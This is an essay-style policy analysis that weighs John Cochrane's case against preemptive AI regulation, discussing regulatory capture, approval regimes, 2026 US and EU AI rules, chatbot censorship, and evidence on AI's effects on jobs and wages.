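Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2013 collection they edited, that scholars diagnose capture too easily. An industry's support for a rule does not prove capture, since a good rule can also benefit the industry. Carpenter and Moss want evidence that firms intended to move policy away from the public interest and succeeded. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which removes only part of regulation's benefit. Cochrane's argument depends on strong capture, and the history of the Civil Aeronautics Board suggests that it sometimes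 occurs.

The book also describes ways to limit capture. Texas, for example, pays a public office to argue for consumers when officials decide on insurance rates, so the officials don't hear only from the companies. Lawmakers can also choose kinds of regulation that give firms less to gain from capture.

Pre-release approval gives them much to gain. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus an official's power to veto the product. Unlike Cochrane, they take no general position on whether such regulation is worthwhile, but they doubt that the Food and Drug Administration's methods would suit the most advanced AI.

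A drug is an identifiable molecule, whereas developers keep changing their AI models and others build products on top of them. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it happens. Nobody knows all the harms AI could cause, let alone their probabilities. Developing and selling a new medicine in secret is also hard, partly because insurers and doctors have to deal with it.

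Carpenter and Ezell also explain that drug companies cooperate with the FDA because they earn most from their newest products and so always need the next approval. An AI company that replaces its models every few months would depend on its regulator even more. This dependence would encourage careful testing, but it would also give officials leverage over the company on matters unrelated to safety.

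A government can require tests, or the publication of their results, without holding a veto. Customers, journalists and courts can then learn about a danger, and a startup does not have to wait for permission to compete. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), also at Hoover, draws another distinction that Cochrane might accept. Koonin thinks governments can regulate how people use AI within their own countries, but that controlling the development of advanced models around the world is much harder.

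### Approval by another name

In 2026 the United States came close to requiring pre-release approval of AI without passing a law. In May, Stoica (2026) wrote in Fortune that more than 60 of President Trump's allies had urged him to require testing and approval. Trump then called off the signing of a draft order, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June set up a voluntary 30-day review. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause that disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

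Within weeks, it had become hard to tell voluntary from compulsory. When Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the US. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Officials published no standard that the models had failed, and Anthropic had to negotiate the models' return in private.

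Without an AI law, officials used export powers that nobody in the industry had expected. Londoño, who writes for Cato and opposes an FDA for AI, concludes that this might be worse than having such an agency. An agency created by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and hear appeals. His argument complicates Cochrane's advice to wait, because Cochrane wants the rule of law. A narrow statute that limited what officials could do might serve his principles better than no statute.

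### Would a regulator censor chatbots?

Cochrane's sharpest objection to pre-release approval is that it would lead to censorship. A chatbot is a means of communication, so an official deciding whether it is safe has to examine its answers. He predicts that the official will begin with "tell me who really won the 2020 election" or a question about Tiananmen Square. A company that needs approval will prepare the answer the official wants without being ordered to.

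China's internet regulator already vets chatbots before the public can use them, and its officials test how they answer politically sensitive questions. An American regulator that tried this would face resistance from US courts, which are very hostile to officials who block speech in advance. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that constitutional protection for speech covers what chatbots write. If judges agree, they would probably strike down a test of political answers.

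Informal pressure is harder to stop. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that newspapers have a tradition of resisting officials, whereas social media companies and their successors are more tempting targets. Cochrane cites *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal pressure on social media companies to remove posts. He says it revealed that the government had used the threat of regulation to censor Facebook and X.

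The Supreme Court made no such finding. In June 2024, three months before the essay appeared, it ruled 6–3 that the two states and five people who had sued lacked standing to seek an order against the officials, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions on the plaintiffs' posts, according to Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*. The Court therefore never decided whether the officials had violated the Constitution. Three dissenting justices would have let the case proceed.

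The case ended in March 2026, when the Trump administration agreed to a court order against the Surgeon General and two federal agencies. Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* reports that the order bars them from threatening platforms over protected speech, but covers only the plaintiffs' own accounts. The Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* describes the ban as permanent. When it settled a related case, the Justice Department (2026) said that social media censorship "encouraged by state and federal government actors" had suppressed a great deal of protected speech. This statement adds little to the evidence, because the department by then answered to a president who had campaigned against the previous administration.

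A better example for Cochrane came in 2025, when Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, pressed AI companies to explain why their chatbots had ranked Trump poorly and suggested that the rankings might amount to consumer fraud. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that Bailey had been one of the lead plaintiffs in *Murthy*. The case supports Cochrane's view of what officials do when they can influence a chatbot. But Bailey relied on an ordinary consumer protection law, so refusing to pass AI laws would not prevent censorship.

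The argument is much weaker against rules on dangerous capabilities. The June 2026 order has the National Security Agency administer classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A tester checking whether a model can break into a network has no reason to ask it about an election. A biological test might be closer to censorship, because instructions for making a virus more dangerous are also words, but a regulator could limit it to a short list of dangerous tasks.

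Cochrane could answer that officials will not keep to the list. Outsiders cannot check a classified test, and an official who dislikes a company could hold up its model on a technical pretext. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring officials to give written reasons and letting companies appeal to a court, but it could not remove it, since some of the evidence would have to stay secret.

### How preemptive is current law?

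The European Union's AI Act comes closest to what Cochrane opposes. Companies that sell AI for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, must show that it meets EU standards before they put it on the market. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The technical standards were late, so without the delay companies would have had to comply before knowing exactly how. Cochrane could fairly blame the delay on writing the rules too early.

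Other parts of the Act are more modest. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, although the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that much depends on how the EU defines an incident.

California took a similar approach after the veto of SB 1047. Its 2025 safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to get approval. The main duties apply only to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million, so they affect the companies that Cochrane suspects of wanting regulation rather than startups.

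SB 53 is still preemptive, since it aims at catastrophes that have not happened. But Cochrane wants governments to wait until they understand the problem concretely, and someone has to supply the information they need. Without a duty to report, the public may learn about a near-accident only if the company chooses to reveal it. Congress may still override such laws. Pillsbury, a law firm, described a bipartisan draft in June 2026 that would temporarily block some state AI rules.

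The US Federal Trade Commission has taken the approach closest to Cochrane's, using laws that apply to every business. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends this general approach, arguing that judges should adapt existing law case by case because early rules invite regulatory capture and biased enforcement.

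However, existing law can also give officials wide discretion. The commission can act against any "unfair or deceptive" practice, a phrase Congress wrote in 1938. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

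## Jobs, wages and the 2026 call to act now

On 13 July 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released the "We Must Act Now" statement. Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which had published Cochrane's "Just Relax" less than two years earlier. The statement makes three claims:

1. AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
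2. It could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Many people could lose their jobs, but living standards could also rise a great deal.
3. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

A technology complements people when it makes their work more valuable, for example by helping a nurse notice an infection early. It displaces them when a hospital can buy software instead of hiring a nurse.

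More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, initially signed *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Within days, Axios put the number at almost 2,000. The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, and included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The statement proposed no particular policy, which made it easier for such different people to agree.

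### Cochrane's objections

Cochrane replied on X that he was glad no "self-appointed 'policy maker'" had steered the steam engine, and that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. He gave fuller reasons on the Cato Institute podcast, where he complained that the signatories had not identified a market failure.

Cochrane is largely right about jobs. Suppose a tax preparer loses her clients to a cheaper chatbot. She is worse off, but her clients and the chatbot's owner gain. Economists would not call this a market failure, just as they would not if the clients had switched to a cheaper human. Acemoglu has a better candidate for a market failure. In a 2020 paper with Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, he estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent, but equipment and software at only about 5 percent. A firm may therefore automate a job that a person could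 do at lower cost before tax. The government could fix this by taxing them more evenly, without having to evaluate AI models.

Cochrane also thinks it is absurd to admit ignorance about AI while proposing to steer it. Korinek's answer, in the organisers' release, is that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. That is a good reason to prepare, but not a reason to steer AI in any particular direction. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author, rewrote the letter's ending to remove the call to steer AI. His version, which Cochrane could probably sign, calls for "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever AI brings.

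Cochrane's last objection is that the statement came from a lab that produces papers on AI and would gain from more money for such research. The statement contains no request for money, and economists can be right about something that also benefits them. Cochrane says that people can react to job losses "in real time", but they can do so only if someone measures those losses as they happen. Brynjolfsson's lab now does this with a dashboard that tracks 4.6 million workers. However, the data come from a private payroll company, ADP, which fits Cochrane's view that such research doesn't need a new government effort.

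### Can anyone steer AI towards helping workers?

Acemoglu refused to sign the first draft of the call, helped to revise it, and then signed. In a post on X reported by Axios, he wrote that the race to build artificial general intelligence amounts to "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". He therefore wants to redirect AI development towards tools that complement people.

His involvement put off the economics blogger Noah Smith. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), Smith says he feared that readers would later associate him with policies he had never seen. He also thinks steering is close to impossible, because inventors do not know whether their inventions will complement workers or replace them. For example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would soon be obsolete, but hospitals then hired more of them and paid them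 more.

Smith's objection is strong because the same model can help workers or replace them. A law firm may use a chatbot to help its junior lawyers work faster or to avoid hiring any. A regulator who looked only at the model could not tell which would happen. Taxes or subsidies might influence the firm's choice, but an official would still have to decide which uses deserved support. Cochrane expects that official to protect whoever has political influence, as cities protected taxi drivers from Uber and may now protect Uber drivers from driverless cars.

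Smith does not share Cochrane's general calm about AI, however. He limits his case for doing nothing to the economy. He calls AI a very severe security threat and says governments must act on that threat.

### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Cochrane accuses people who fear mass unemployment of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so each task a machine takes over eliminates a job for good. He describes several ways automation leads to new work.

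Most jobs are bundles of tasks. Cochrane says that if AI answered his email, he could spend much more time on other things. AI could also make it easier to start a company, since two people might compete with a large organisation if software handled their legal and personnel work. When workers produce more, competition lowers the price of their product, so customers buy more of it.

An example with invented numbers shows when this last effect saves jobs. Suppose a town employs 100 bookkeepers. AI doubles the work each can do, and competition cuts the price of bookkeeping in half. The town will still need 100 bookkeepers if it buys twice as much bookkeeping. How much it buys depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is *e*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2ᵉ. Each bookkeeper does twice as much,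 so employment is multiplied by 2ᵉ ÷ 2.

| Elasticity of demand | Bookkeeping sold | Bookkeepers employed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 141 | +41% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 100 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 71 | −29% |

Cochrane's favourite example, cloth, belongs in the top row. According to the economist James Bessen, nineteenth-century machines eliminated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of American weavers grew because people bought so much more of it. Food belongs in the bottom row because people can eat only so much. Tractors therefore destroyed farm jobs, but the workers or their children found jobs in other industries, which is the best evidence against the lump-of-labour view. Nobody can tell from the theory alone whether demand for software or legal advice will behave like demand for cloth or for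 food.

Cochrane acknowledges that skilled handloom weavers lost wages. Brad DeLong, an economic historian who reposted Smith's essay, thinks the danger is a much faster version of their collapse, which lasted from about 1775 to 1850.

### His figures from memory

Cochrane quoted several statistics from memory on the podcast, and the transcript is machine-made, so some of the errors may not be his.

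| Cochrane's figure | Official data |
|---|---|
| 70 percent of Americans worked on farms in 1900 | About 41 percent of the workforce. The share was near 70 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century. |
| 2.5 million people lose jobs each month and 2.6 million find them | In 2025, employers hired roughly 5 million people a month and about as many left. About 1.7 million of those who left had been laid off or dismissed. |
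| Unemployment has been 4.1 percent for a couple of years, a level last seen in the 1960s | It rose to about 4.5 percent in late 2025, and had been as low as 3.4 percent in 2023. |

The errors do little damage to his argument, and the correct turnover figures help it. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that Acemoglu considers it likely that 10 percent of jobs will be displaced within a decade. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so that would mean 16 million lost jobs, or about 130,000 a month if the losses came evenly. Employers already lay off or dismiss 13 times as many people each month.

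But a bookkeeper who loses her job in an ordinary month can look for another bookkeeping job. If AI has taken over bookkeeping, she has to start again in a new trade, probably at lower pay. The economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when their employers shrank in the early 1980s. Several years later, these workers still earned about a quarter less than they would have otherwise.

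### What the statistics show

Cochrane said in July that AI was visible everywhere "except in the productivity statistics and the labor force statistics". A modest boost to productivity from AI would be hard to see at first. Output per hour in US businesses has grown by roughly 2 percent a year on average since the Second World War, but the rate often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next.

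The employment figures are more troubling for young workers. When Bourne mentioned the Stanford research on 22- to 25-year-olds, Cochrane called the evidence "anecdotal", but it comes from the payroll records of millions of people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

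Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. This supports Acemoglu's view that the distinction between automating and complementing work matters, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell in advance which of the two a use of AI will do.

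Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not prove that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Cochrane blamed graduates with degrees in subjects such as communications and gender studies. That would explain the gap only if such degrees had become less useful after 2022, and mainly in jobs exposed to AI. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer jobs, so a slump in the technology industry cannot fully explain it.

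Evidence from other countries is mixed. Researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked worker surveys to official records and found that chatbots had had almost no effect on pay or working hours by 2024. Their method comes closer to measuring cause because it compares workers who adopted chatbots with similar workers who did not. But their data end well before the Stanford gap reached its present size.

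The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, compared US white-collar employment with its pre-pandemic trend. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that it found a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, due to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. This method is the least informative about cause, because it counts all jobs missing relative to the old trend, whatever the reason. The institute's own *Rough time for office workers* (2026) had mentioned that companies were correcting excessive pandemic hiring as well as automating.

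AI may also be affecting pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations where people used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found changes in employment but not in base pay. Edlich and Slok found the largest effect among low-paid workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic and whose wage growth might have slowed anyway. The two studies also measured exposure to AI differently, which matters because, as Slok pointed out in July, the common measures disagree most about jobs such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

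Cochrane can still say that AI has not caused mass unemployment. But his claim that "we're not even beginning to see anything on a factual basis" was too strong when he made it, and the evidence against it has grown since.

### If AI can do nearly all work

Cochrane concedes that the long-run issue is wages rather than jobs. He points out that India has more jobs than the United States because it has more people, but its workers earn far less. In *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a commenter objects that AI might drive wages below what people need to live on.

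If AI can do an hour of an accountant's work for $2 in computing and electricity, no employer will pay an accountant more than $2 for that hour. If AI can do every other job as cheaply, she cannot earn more by retraining. She might still have work, as critics of the lump-of-labour fallacy predict, but it would not pay enough to cover her rent.

Economists often reply that people would still have work because of comparative advantage. Computing power is limited, so companies would use it where it is most valuable and leave the rest to people. While computing is scarce, an hour of AI work would also cost more than $2 to rent, so the accountant could charge more. But companies would keep building data centres as long as the rent exceeded the cost, which would push down the rent and her wage with it. Comparative advantage therefore doesn't guarantee that people's work would pay enough to live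 on.

Cochrane says the men who drove horse wagons found other work after the steam engine arrived. But the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. They could still pull carts, but that work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

Even then, people might fare better than horses. AI would make many goods cheaper, so $2 could buy more than it does today, and customers might still pay extra for a human teacher or musician. Food and housing are harder to make cheaper, since they require land and energy, which AI companies would also bid for.

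Cochrane does not answer this objection. He says wages will rise for people who know how to use AI, which assumes that AI will still need people to use it. He also expects our grandchildren to be "dramatically better off" if AI succeeds as its developers predict. The history he relies on cannot settle the matter, because no earlier machine could do nearly all human work. He could reply that AI won't be able to either, but he says nobody can make that kind of forecast.

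However, the objection is a weak argument for preemptive regulation. An economy in which machines made everything cheaply could be very efficient and still leave most people without an income. Cochrane's test for regulation is whether there is a market failure, so it would not cover this problem. The natural remedy would be to share the proceeds, perhaps through the "broad safety net" he mentions. Governments now raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so they would have to tax the owners of capital more. It would make sense to work out how before wages collapsed.

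### Newsom's order and the freedom to fire

California has begun to study such questions under an executive order on AI and jobs that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in May 2026. Cochrane called the order a useful guide to the thinking of centrist Democrats. He mocked the ideas it raises, such as worker-owned companies and subsidised employment, as "the same old answers in search of a new question", and added that Fresno's unemployment has nothing to do with AI.

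The order is mostly a research programme. Truth on the Market's *The AI Jobs Panic Comes to Sacramento*, which is as hostile as Cochrane, lists reviews of research and of collective bargaining, studies of new safety-net programmes, and an employment dashboard. State agencies will also study ways to direct some of AI companies' revenue to uses chosen by the state, which is closer to the steering Cochrane fears. But the dashboard makes sense if governments are to follow his advice and wait until they see a problem.

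The order also calls for revisions to California's law on mass layoffs, which already requires many employers to give workers 60 days' notice. Cochrane's criticism is more relevant here. He argues that employers hesitate to hire people they cannot easily dismiss, as in Europe, where he puts the cost of firing someone at $100,000. The cost varies greatly between European countries, but economists have generally found that strict rules on dismissal reduce hiring as well as firing. This hurts newcomers most, and they already seem to be having trouble in jobs exposed to AI.

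Making firing easier would do little in the United States, though, because most private employers there can already dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason. The gap for young workers appeared anyway. Denmark combines fairly easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and retraining, which would suit Cochrane's wish for both a flexible economy and a safety net. In California, he might do more good by arguing against the rules that make housing scarce. A bookkeeper in Fresno who loses her job to AI may find an opening in San Jose but be unable to afford a flat there.
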